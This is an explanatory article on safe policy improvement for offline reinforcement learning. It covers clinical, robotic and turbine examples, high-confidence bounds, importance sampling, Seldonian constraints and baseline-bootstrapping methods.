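# Safety guarantees for learned policies when trial and error is costly

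## Why a learned policy is judged against the one already in use

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program takes an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds shifts toward the actions that earn more. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A program learning a board game can lose its first million games without harming anyone. In a hospital or a power station, early mistakes can hurt patients or damage machinery, so developers there often use records of past decisions instead, and the policy they produce has never been run.

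Safe policy improvement is one way to vouch for a learned policy before it is used. It guarantees, with a stated probability, that the new policy is not worse than the current one by more than a stated margin. The current policy, which researchers call the baseline policy, may be the habits of a hospital's clinicians, a conventional controller on a machine, or human driving.

### What a trial costs

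A program that learned to treat intensive-care patients by trying doses and seeing who recovered would have to give some patients doses that look harmful. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) calls that risk unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Intensive care otherwise looks ideal for a learning program, because doctors adjust oxygen, fluids, insulin and blood-pressure drugs many times a day and their hospitals record most of these changes.

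Formal trials are slow. UK-ROX compared only two rules for patients on ventilators, which were to aim for a blood oxygen saturation of 90% or to carry on as usual. *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* (Skrifvars and Aneman, 2025) reports that the comparison took 16,500 patients in 97 intensive care units, and CHEST Physician's *No benefit found for conservative oxygen therapy* dates recruitment from May 2021 to November 2024. Within 90 days, 35.4% of patients under the lower target had died, against 34.9% under usual care. The adjusted difference was 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 2.0. After three and a half years, the investigators still could not tell which rule was better, though they had good evidence that the lower target causes no more than about two extra deaths per hundred patients.

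According to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, a 2001 trial of 1,548 surgical patients at a single centre found that using insulin to hold blood glucose between 4.4 and 6.1 mmol/L reduced deaths, and professional bodies soon recommended the practice. It spread before anyone had tested it on that scale. NICE-SUGAR, a later trial in 6,104 patients, found that mortality at 90 days was 27.5% under intensive insulin and 24.9% under a looser rule (*The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome*). The latest pooled analysis, *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024), found no significant difference in deaths (27.3% against 26.8%), but severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar, was 3.38 times as likely under intensive control.

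Trial and error on a robot mostly takes time and wears out the hardware. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a small arm that practised unattended, moving a cube into a tray and back out, with a log of the resources each attempt used. In its first ten-minute session the arm made 11 attempts and succeeded in six. A success took 18 to 40 seconds. A failure ran to the limit of about 48 seconds, so failures took 56% of the time in which the arm was executing a policy. Every attempt also wore the joints, and a person had to step in once. Near the end the arm failed twice in a row, hovering a centimetre or two above the cube, and its scheduling rule would have kept assigning it more attempts.

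These demands limit the number of robot trials, but don't rule them out. In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an arm on five tasks, such as sorting and insertion, in an average of 64 minutes per task. The benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026) completed 180 physical trials in about 3.4 hours. More complicated hardware makes trials more demanding. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes learning by the same recipe as substantially more resource-intensive for a hand with 16 degrees of freedom, since every exploratory mistake uses up robot time, resets and attention to the hardware.

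A large gas turbine is a single expensive machine that has to keep producing power. Its controller adjusts the fuel valves of a combustion chamber at around 1,600 °C, where heat and noise can set off vibrations under the wrong conditions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Simulations could help head off billion-dollar problem* explains that these vibrations can damage parts, shut down operations and even shake the machinery apart. Learning by trial and error on a turbine would also be slow. In Siemens' *Maschinenlernen*, a 2017 profile of two of the company's inventors, Steffen Udluft estimated that a turbine would have to run for about 100 years to supply the amount of data that reinforcement learning then usually needed. Udluft and Volkmar Sterzing developed methods that work on small sets of recorded data, and these methods have been used in real plants. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner*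 page offers a controller that includes a learned policy and reports a reduction in nitrogen oxides of about 10%. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that it has been deployed on four turbines.

### The basic concepts, in a small hospital

Suppose every patient in a small unit arrives with low blood pressure, and the doctor either gives fluid or starts a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. Four hours later the patient is either stable or in shock. In this made-up example, 50% of patients given fluid are stable by then, compared with 70% of those given the vasopressor. Of the stable patients, 90% survive, compared with 40% of those in shock.

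This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states (here low pressure, stable, shock, and the two endings) and a set of actions. It also has transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action, and rewards, which here are 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the patient's earlier history. Most papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The small hospital has only one reward, at the end, so it doesn't need a discount factor.

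A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. One stay might be recorded as low pressure, fluid, shock, death, reward 0. The value of a policy is the average total reward it would earn if used, which in this unit is its survival rate. Always giving fluid has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. Always starting the vasopressor has a value of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. The doctors currently give each treatment to half their patients, more or less at random, so the baseline policy has a value of 70%.

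Nobody in the unit knows the 50% and 70% figures. An online learner would find them out by treating patients and adjusting as it went. An offline learner has only a fixed set of records and can't run new trials. The policy that produced those records is called the behaviour policy. It is usually also the baseline, but the two differ if, for example, the hospital changed its protocol after the records were made.

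### The guarantee

The central condition is

Pr( V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

and Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, use it in almost exactly this form. V(new) is the true value of the policy that the algorithm returns, which no one can observe until the policy runs. V(baseline) is the true value of present practice. The margin ζ (zeta) is the accepted loss of value relative to the baseline. The failure probability δ (delta) is the accepted chance that the whole procedure returns a policy that breaks the guarantee, and Pr stands for probability.

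The word "improvement" overstates the guarantee, because a policy slightly worse than the baseline still satisfies the condition whenever ζ is above zero. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ζ is a slack parameter, so improvement need not follow. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses a stricter definition with no margin, under which a policy is safe if it performs at least as well as the baseline.

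For example, if baseline survival is 70% and the hospital accepts a margin of 2 percentage points, the minimum acceptable survival rate is 68%. The hospital sets δ at 5%. This means that if the entire procedure were repeated 100 times, each time using records from new patients treated under the doctors' usual practice, on average at most 5 repetitions could return a policy whose true survival rate is below 68%.

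In the small hospital, failures come from chance differences in the records. Suppose a naive algorithm adopts whichever treatment had more survivors in the records, and keeps the doctors' practice if there is a tie. If each batch holds 20 patients on each treatment, fluid will have more survivors by luck in about one batch in five. The algorithm then returns "always give fluid", which has a true survival rate of 65% and breaks the guarantee. Its failure rate is therefore near 20%, four times what the hospital accepts. With 200 patients on each treatment, this happens in only about one batch in 80, which is well within the hospital's limit. A hospital could not do this calculation because it doesn't know the true survival rates, so a proof has to hold whatever they are.

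The 5% limits how often the method will produce a policy with a survival rate below 68%, across the data sets the hospital might have gathered. It is not the share of patients who come to harm. A policy that comfortably meets the guarantee can still be worse for particular patients, because value is an average. Once the hospital has learned a policy from its records, that policy's survival rate is either above 68% or it isn't. If 100 similar hospitals each ran the method on their own records, up to five of them, on average, would get a policy below 68%, and those hospitals couldn't tell this from the guarantee alone.

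*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) writes the condition in a second way, holding the data fixed and taking the probability over the Markov decision processes that might have produced them. This is a Bayesian statement about what to believe given the data. The paper's experiments, however, test performance across repeated draws of the data. They generated a random data set, trained a policy on it and computed the policy's performance, and repeated this 100,000 times.

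### Why the standard is relative

A learned policy is judged against the current one partly for institutional reasons. Petrik and colleagues observe that a manager in a hospital or an investment firm does not usually allow an untested policy to run without some assurance about how it compares with the one in use. Mistakes may also be slow to show. Laroche and colleagues mention crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome takes years to appear and a bad update could stay in force all that time. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, add that real deployments are often incremental. A clinician can review a short list of changes to existing practice much more easily than a whole new regime.

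The statistical reasons seem to matter more, because they determine what anyone can prove. Recorded data usually come from the baseline, so its value is the only one that can be estimated directly from them. A thousand past hospital stays with 70% survival are enough to estimate the true rate to within about three percentage points, without a model of the disease. For a policy that treats patients differently, the only direct evidence comes from stays in which doctors happened to do what it would have done.

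Errors in a model also tend to cancel when it is used to compare two policies. Suppose the small hospital believed that 90% of stable patients survive, but the true figure is 85%. The baseline's value drops from 70% to 67%, and the value of "always vasopressor" drops from 75% to 71.5%. Both estimates were at least three points too high, but the gap between them shrinks by only half a point. Petrik and colleagues build their method on this. The usual test compares a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the baseline. They criticise it because, when uncertainty is large, even the baseline can fail that test against itself. Their method compares the two policies under the same possible model each time, and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline.

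Finally, the baseline is always available. An algorithm that finds too little evidence for a change can return the present policy, which satisfies the condition with certainty. A careful algorithm in the small hospital, with 20 patients per treatment, ought to do this. The guarantee can therefore be met with any amount of data, although an algorithm that keeps the present policy for lack of evidence learns nothing. The guarantee also depends on the quality of present practice, and doing no worse than a poor baseline is a weak assurance.

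A learned policy can instead be judged against a fixed minimum. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) does this in a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. The reward rises with fuel, which stands for power output, and falls with "humming", the vibration that can damage the machine. Any step with a reward below −1 counts as fatal, and the program must explore without ever taking one. The existing controller serves as a backup that steers the turbine back from unfamiliar states, but its performance does not set the standard. A fixed minimum is sensible for a physical limit, because a combustion chamber cracks at the same vibration under any controller.

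Survival has no such natural threshold, and the intensive care trials show that a fixed number can be too strict in one setting and too lenient in another. If the floor were 70% survival after 90 days, usual care in UK-ROX would fail with 65.1% of patients alive, so a hospital could reject its own current practice and have nothing to replace it. In NICE-SUGAR, the looser insulin rule had 75.1% survival, so a new policy could lose five points and still pass. Intensive insulin would have passed with 72.5% survival, although it was 2.6 points worse than the looser rule and would have failed a comparison that allowed a margin of 2 points.

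### What different kinds of evidence can show

The guarantee is proved under assumptions, and whether they hold on a real ward or road has to be tested. Researchers can check δ directly only in a simulator, where they can draw thousands of data sets, train a policy on each and compute its true value. Their results describe the simulated world and may not carry over to the real one.

Each patient in past records received only one course of treatment, so researchers have to infer how a different one would have turned out. Estimating the value of one policy from data that another produced is called off-policy evaluation. Most medical studies have done only this. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline learning from 2016 to 2026 and found that 45 relied solely on historical data, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a prospective trial in humans.

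Physical robot trials measure success directly, but a few dozen attempts leave wide uncertainty about the result. In medicine, a randomised trial gives the fairest comparison with current care, and its non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss, serves much the same purpose as ζ. But the trial tests only one policy, learned from one data set, so it can show that this policy stays within the margin without showing how often the method that produced it would fail. Driverless cars have now covered enough distance for analysts to compare them with human drivers on fairly rare events, such as injury crashes. However, journeys are not randomly assigned to driverless cars and human drivers, so the comparison depends on how closely analysts can match the roads and conditions.

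## Testing a candidate policy on records it was not trained on

If a hospital learns a policy from its records and then tests it on those same records, the policy will usually look better than it is, because the search picked it partly for results that were due to chance. The standard remedy in machine learning is to hold back some of the data for testing. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) built a guarantee on this idea in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*.

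The user chooses a failure probability δ and a minimum acceptable value, which for safe policy improvement is the baseline's value less the margin ζ. The method then has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value, which is a number that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ.
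4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise answer "no solution found", and the current policy stays in use.

An unacceptable policy can pass only if the bound exceeds its true value, so at most a fraction δ of runs return an unacceptable policy. The fraction of returned policies that are unacceptable can be higher. For example, if δ is 0.05 and the search finds only unacceptable candidates, at least 95% of runs will return nothing, but every policy returned will be unacceptable.

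The minimum is also a fixed number that someone has to supply. Thomas and colleagues used an estimate of the initial policy's value in their experiments, and δ does not cover errors in that estimate. If a hospital believes its survival rate is 68% when it is really 70%, a policy with 69% survival can correctly pass the test and still be worse than current practice.

### Why the search may submit only one candidate

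Suppose the search produced two candidates, both below the minimum, and the hospital tested both on the same records. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. The hospital makes a mistake if either one passes, so its risk can be as high as 10%. Testing thousands of policies this way would make the 5% limit meaningless. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and the method avoids it by using only the training set for the search and then testing a single policy.

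A failed candidate yields nothing, so the program should search for one that is likely to pass. For each policy it considers, it uses the training set to predict what the lower bound would be on a test set of the planned size. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated value. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

With few trajectories, the search still tends to find policies that look excellent in training and then fail. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the new policy with the initial one. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, a half-and-half mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The program chooses the proportion by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking on the rest.

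### Estimating a policy's value from another policy's records

Step 3 needs an estimate of how the candidate would perform, from records that a different policy produced. The method uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would have produced more often. The importance weight of a trajectory τ with actions a₁ to a_T in states s₁ to s_T is

w(τ) = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

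where π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and π_b(a|s) is the same for the behaviour policy. Multiplying the weight by the trajectory's total reward R(τ) gives the importance-weighted return.

The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, meaning that it is right on average over repeated data sets. To see why, write out the probability of a whole trajectory. It is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and w(τ) equals P_new(τ) / P_b(τ). Therefore

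E_b[ w(τ) R(τ) ] = Σ P_b(τ) × [P_new(τ) / P_b(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ P_new(τ) R(τ) = V(new)

where the sums run over all possible trajectories. Nobody needs a model of the disease or the machine.

In the small hospital, doctors give fluid or a vasopressor with probability 0.5 each. To evaluate the policy "always vasopressor", we give each vasopressor patient a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and each fluid patient a weight of 0. Half the patients receive the vasopressor and 75% of them survive, so the average weighted return is 0.5 × 2 × 0.75 = 75%, which is the policy's true value.

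The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the analyst knows the behaviour probabilities. If the hospital's analysts wrongly thought that doctors chose the vasopressor 40% of the time, they would use a weight of 2.5 and estimate survival at 94%. More records would make them more confident in this wrong estimate. They could detect the error by noticing that the weights average 1.25, when correct weights average 1, but smaller errors are harder to spot.

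*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors in the assumed action probabilities affect two newer methods, using an inventory simulator where the policy that generated the records chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. With the correct probabilities, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true value in 98% and 96% of runs. When most of the assumed probabilities were off by 0.01, these figures fell to 84% and 90%. A website that chooses advertisements by computer can log the exact probabilities, but a hospital has to infer them from what its doctors did.

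The second assumption is overlap, which means that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy would take. If doctors never gave the vasopressor, the records would contain nothing about its effects. A companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), proves that a missing action makes the estimate too low on average if returns are never negative. A lower bound is then still valid without overlap, but it may be too low to be useful.

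Finally, the proof assumes that the environment stays the same, so future patients must come from the same population as past ones and respond to treatment in the same way. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate when this assumption fails, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because users' behaviour shifts.

### Why long trajectories defeat the estimate

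A record's weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step, so the spread of the weights grows exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, suppose the behaviour policy chooses evenly between two actions at each step, while the new policy takes its preferred action with probability 0.9. Each preferred action in a record multiplies its weight by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so a record of 20 preferred actions has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000.

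The new policy would produce this trajectory 12% of the time, but the behaviour policy produces it only about once in a million. A data set of 10,000 trajectories will almost certainly not contain it, so the estimate will leave it out. If the trajectory does appear with a return of 1, it alone adds nearly 13 to the average, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. The usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw². With 20 patients on each treatment, evaluating "always vasopressor" gives 40² / 80 = 20, the number of patients who received it. In the two-action example, the average squared weight is 1.64 per step, so the effective sample size for n trajectories of T steps is roughly n / 1.64^T.

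| Decisions per trajectory | Largest possible weight | Effective sample size of 100,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 61,000 |
| 5 | 19 | 8,400 |
| 10 | 357 | 710 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 5 |

These figures are theoretical. Applying the formula to real records can give an answer that looks much better than it should, because the trajectories with enormous weights are usually missing from the data.

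Researchers can keep the weights small by considering only policies close to past practice. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez also restrict the goals, looking for reward functions whose resulting policies stay near past performance and can be evaluated with confidence. They tried the method on the problem of weaning patients from ventilators.

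### Three ways to compute the lower bound

An average of weighted returns needs a margin for chance error, which concentration inequalities provide without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. The best known, Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts a penalty proportional to the largest possible weighted return. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) contrasts this with Bernstein-type bounds, which depend mainly on the average squared weight and are usually tighter.

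Thomas and colleagues showed in the companion paper how loose both types of bound can be. They generated 100,000 trajectories, each limited to 20 steps, from mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. A Bernstein-type bound gave about −130,000.

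Their solution was to cap the weighted returns. Replacing every value above a threshold c with c can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With n trajectories the bound becomes

V(new) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2S² ln(2/δ) / n )

where Ȳ is the mean of the capped returns and S² is their variance. The penalty in the middle now grows with c instead of with the largest possible return. At the best threshold, around 100, it was less than 0.01, and the lower bound came out at 0.154. The threshold has to be chosen on separate data, so the method spends a twentieth of the records on it.

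*High Confidence Policy Improvement* compares this bound with two approximate ones. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true with enough trajectories. The bootstrap draws new samples from the recorded returns (2,000 here) and uses the spread of their averages. To measure the error rates, Thomas and colleagues ran 100,000 trials in which they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution with a known mean, and checked how often a 95% lower bound exceeded that mean.

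| Bound | Extra assumption | Measured error (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Capped concentration inequality | None | None in any trial |
| Student's t-test | The average is normally distributed | Well below 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
| Bootstrap | The recorded returns represent the true distribution | About 5% at all sample sizes |

The simulation was a fairly mild test because it used a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, which almost never produces a value ten times its mean. The largest weighted return in the mountain car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. Missing a few huge values usually makes a lower bound too low, which is the safe direction, but neither the t-test nor the bootstrap guarantees this. Thomas and colleagues call a method "semi-safe" if it relies on either one.

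### Results in the gridworld, mountain car and marketing

The 2015 policy improvement paper used δ = 5% throughout. Its gridworld was a four-by-four board where the program moved from one corner to the opposite one and lost a point with each step. The new method reached better policies within the 1,400 trajectories on the paper's chart, while conservative policy iteration, an earlier algorithm with a proof of steady improvement, needed more than 1,400 to make even one change.

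In mountain car, the program never changed the policy when it used the concentration inequality with 50 trajectories. With 900 trajectories it found safe improvements, and cross-validation reduced that number to 400. The bootstrap needed the fewest trajectories, and when the program updated its policy repeatedly, it found improvements after as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The third problem was choosing advertisements for website visitors, using data from a Fortune 20 company. The method also found improvements there, within about 3,000 visitors' trajectories.

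Thomas and colleagues counted how often the program wrongly declared a policy safe. This never happened in the gridworld or in marketing, and the rate in mountain car was below 0.6%. The gridworld result is good evidence because it comes from 100 trials. The marketing result is weaker evidence because it comes from only ten, and a method with a 5% risk of error in each trial would make no errors in ten trials 60% of the time.

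The companion paper's marketing example needed far more data. In a simulator built from a Fortune 50 company's records, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and a proposed one earned 0.086, or 12% more. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million trajectories to raise the 95% lower bound on the proposed policy's value above the existing policy's value, and the bound was then only 0.077. If clicks are roughly independent, a direct experiment with about 11,000 visitors on each policy would have had an 80% chance of detecting the same gain.

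The difference between 3,000 and 2 million trajectories probably arises partly because the policy improvement method searches for candidates that will be easy to verify, whereas here another program had already chosen the policy. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day and could collect 2 million trajectories in a week or two. UK-ROX recruited less than a hundredth of that number in its whole run. Data is even scarcer in robotics, and *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) rules out these exact bounds there because they need too much of it.

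### Repeated updates

Most organisations would update a policy more than once. If each update has a 5% risk of adopting an unacceptable policy, and the updates are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 updates is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The 2015 paper includes a version of the method for repeated use, which runs the best policy accepted so far, adds the new trajectories to its records, and looks for another improvement. The risk over k rounds is at most kδ, according to Thomas (2017), *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, which corrects the 2δ misprinted in the original. At 5% per round, this limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. Thomas leaves open whether the lower limit for independent updates holds, because successive rounds share training data.

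Reusing test data also biases the tests of later candidates, because earlier results on those data influenced which policy ran next and therefore which new data were collected. The strict version of the procedure empties the test set after each accepted policy. Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant that keeps the old data, because they expect a small bias and a large gain in sample size. All their repeated-update experiments used this variant, so the low error rates in those experiments come from a procedure whose exact guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

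The simplest remedy is to divide δ among the planned updates. For a total risk of 5% over 20 updates, each gets 0.25%. The amount of data needed grows slowly as each share shrinks, because δ enters the bound through a logarithm. Going from 5% to 0.25% raises ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 6.7, so each update needs about 1.8 times as much data for the same precision. If the number of updates is unknown, the first can have half of δ, the second a quarter, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ.

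Dividing δ does not stop the losses allowed by the margin from adding up. If each new policy can be up to 2 percentage points worse than the previous one, 20 updates could in principle lose 40 points without breaking any guarantee. Comparing every update with the original baseline prevents this.

Analysts also like to check results as data come in and stop once the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% bound is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, because each extra look is another chance for the bound to be wrong. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ, so analysts can look as often as they like. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) developed such bounds for contextual bandits, which are problems with one decision per case. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) extended them to cases where the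 analyst does not know the largest possible weight.

Many of these bounds come from an imaginary bet. Suppose someone claims that "always vasopressor" has a survival rate of at most 50%. A gambler who doubts this starts with 1 unit and stakes a fifth of their money on each patient. If the patient receives the vasopressor and survives, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.6; otherwise it is multiplied by 0.8. If the true rate is exactly 50%, a quarter of all patients receive the vasopressor and survive, so the bet is fair, with an average factor of 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the hospital can reject the claim with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true one, even if it checks the total after every patient. At the true rate of 75%, reaching 20 units takes about 80 patients.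 The lower bound is the smallest claimed survival rate that the hospital cannot yet reject.

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses confidence sequences to compare many policies at once. The method divides the error probability among the candidates and drops one when the upper bound on its value falls below another's lower bound. The number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and the inverse square of the gap between the best two. Adding candidates therefore requires few extra records, but halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. The method assumes that the behaviour probabilities are known and that policy values stay constant over time. Its guarantee on running time also requires stable weights, which sufficient overlap ensures.

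### Constraints other than average reward

A policy can earn more reward on average and still do more of something the user wants to avoid. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the held-out test to constraints of the user's choice. They call the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

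Pr( g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

There can be several constraints, each with its own δ. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case in which the undesirable behaviour is a fall in average reward.

The 2019 paper's main example of sequential decisions is insulin dosing before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that low blood sugar should be no more common than under the initial dosing rule. A conventional algorithm often returned policies that made it more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. Zero failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, which is well below 5%. But the supplement describes the algorithm as "quasi-Seldonian", meaning it relies on a reasonable but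 inexact assumption, such as a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues also say the framework cannot prevent harm that the user did not think to specify.

When an analyst checks a constraint on harm using data from another policy, a direct estimate of the new policy's injury rate tends to be too low, because it omits injuries on trajectories missing from the records. A long tail and poor overlap therefore tend to make the new policy look safer than it is. The analyst can avoid this by scoring each trajectory 1 if it was free of injury and 0 if not, and computing a lower bound on the new policy's average score.

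Importance weights are unnecessary when the candidate can be run safely during the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to three small language models. The candidate model answers held-out prompts, a second model scores the answers for harmfulness, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average score. The guarantee covers only the scores, so its value depends on how accurately the second model measures harmfulness.

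The test also does not repair a policy that fails. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solutions but cannot regulate a policy that someone else trained.

### Recent work on narrower intervals

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes high-confidence off-policy evaluation as relatively underdeveloped, but there has been clear progress for single decisions. In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) spread the gambler's money over many different stakes at once, which removes the need to choose a stake or a cap. The width of their bound depends on the standard deviation of the weighted rewards. In their experiments, the bound outperformed existing methods for selecting policies. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*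 (2026) uses a similar bound and divides δ among all the candidates.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) bounds each candidate's improvement over the behaviour policy directly, so it needs no fixed minimum. It keeps the behaviour policy unless some candidate's lower bound is above zero. The bounds hold for all candidates simultaneously, but the guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples.

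When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the intervals for its estimated value are still very wide. Mandyam and colleagues tested importance sampling in the inventory simulator, where the true value was about −429, and the 95% interval was over 1,900 wide. Adding artificial trajectories from a learned model shrank the interval to about 55, but it no longer contained the true value. Their own method uses the real trajectories to correct the model's errors. In a sepsis simulator, where the true value was −0.56, it narrowed the interval from about 1.5 to 1.2, and the interval contained the true value in 48 of 50 runs. This is still too wide to distinguish most policies from the baseline.

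Much of this width comes from the method rather than a shortage of information. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the example of records from a policy that acts entirely at random. A moderately large set of them contains enough information to evaluate any policy, yet the variance of importance sampling still grows exponentially with trajectory length. Importance sampling treats each trajectory as a single unit, so it cannot combine the first half of one patient's stay with the second half of another's. Such combinations are valid if the Markov assumption holds, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes estimators whose error then grows only polynomially with length. The same assumption lets an algorithm count how often each action appears in each state and keep the baseline's choice where the count is low.

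## Keeping to the baseline where data are thin

A held-out test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. If a hospital's new policy is clearly better for common types of patient but doubtful for rare ones, and it fails the test, the hospital loses the good changes along with the doubtful ones. The alternative is to restrict the new policy in advance so that it differs from the baseline only on decisions for which there are enough records.

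### Robust baseline regret

Petrik and colleagues start with a model of the environment estimated from the records. They attach an error limit to every state-action pair, meaning every combination of a state and an action taken there. The limit says how far the estimated probabilities of the next state can be from the true ones, and every model within the limits counts as possible. The method then solves

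max over policies π of { min over possible models M of [ V(π, M) − V(baseline, M) ] }

where V(π, M) is the value π would have if M were the true model. Keeping the baseline gives a gain of exactly zero under every model, so the best worst-case gain is never negative. If the true model is among the possible ones, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

The policy with the best worst-case gain may have to be random. Suppose change A gains 1 unit if model X is true and nothing if model Y is true, while change B does the opposite. Either change alone has a worst-case gain of zero. Choosing between them by coin toss gains half a unit on average under both models.

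Petrik and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. Both policies run in the same model, so the worst model must lower the new policy's return while keeping the baseline's high, and a transition that lowers one often lowers the other.

The problem becomes easy if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline then has the same value in every possible model, and standard methods can find the policy with the best worst case. Petrik and colleagues therefore suggest an approximation that sets the error to zero for the baseline's actions, because the records usually contain plenty of them. Laroche and colleagues object that some baselines occasionally take every action in every state, in which case the approximation sets every error to zero and treats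 the estimated model as exact.

### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues replaced the worst-case search with a simple rule called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the resampling method for confidence bounds.

Petrik and colleagues had already shown that if every state-action pair appears often enough in the records, the best policy in the estimated model is close to the true optimum, and therefore safe. Real data almost never meet this condition. Laroche and colleagues found that even in very small problems, some pair is almost always missing. SPIBB lets some pairs fall short and works as follows:

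1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the records.
2. Put every pair that appears fewer than N∧ times in an uncertain set. N∧ is the count threshold.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities and average rewards from the records.
4. Find the policy with the highest value in this estimated model, on condition that π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) for every pair in the uncertain set, where π_b is the baseline.

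Step 4 alternates between computing the value of each action under the current policy and improving that policy. In each state, the improvement step copies the baseline's probability for every uncertain action. It then assigns all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value.

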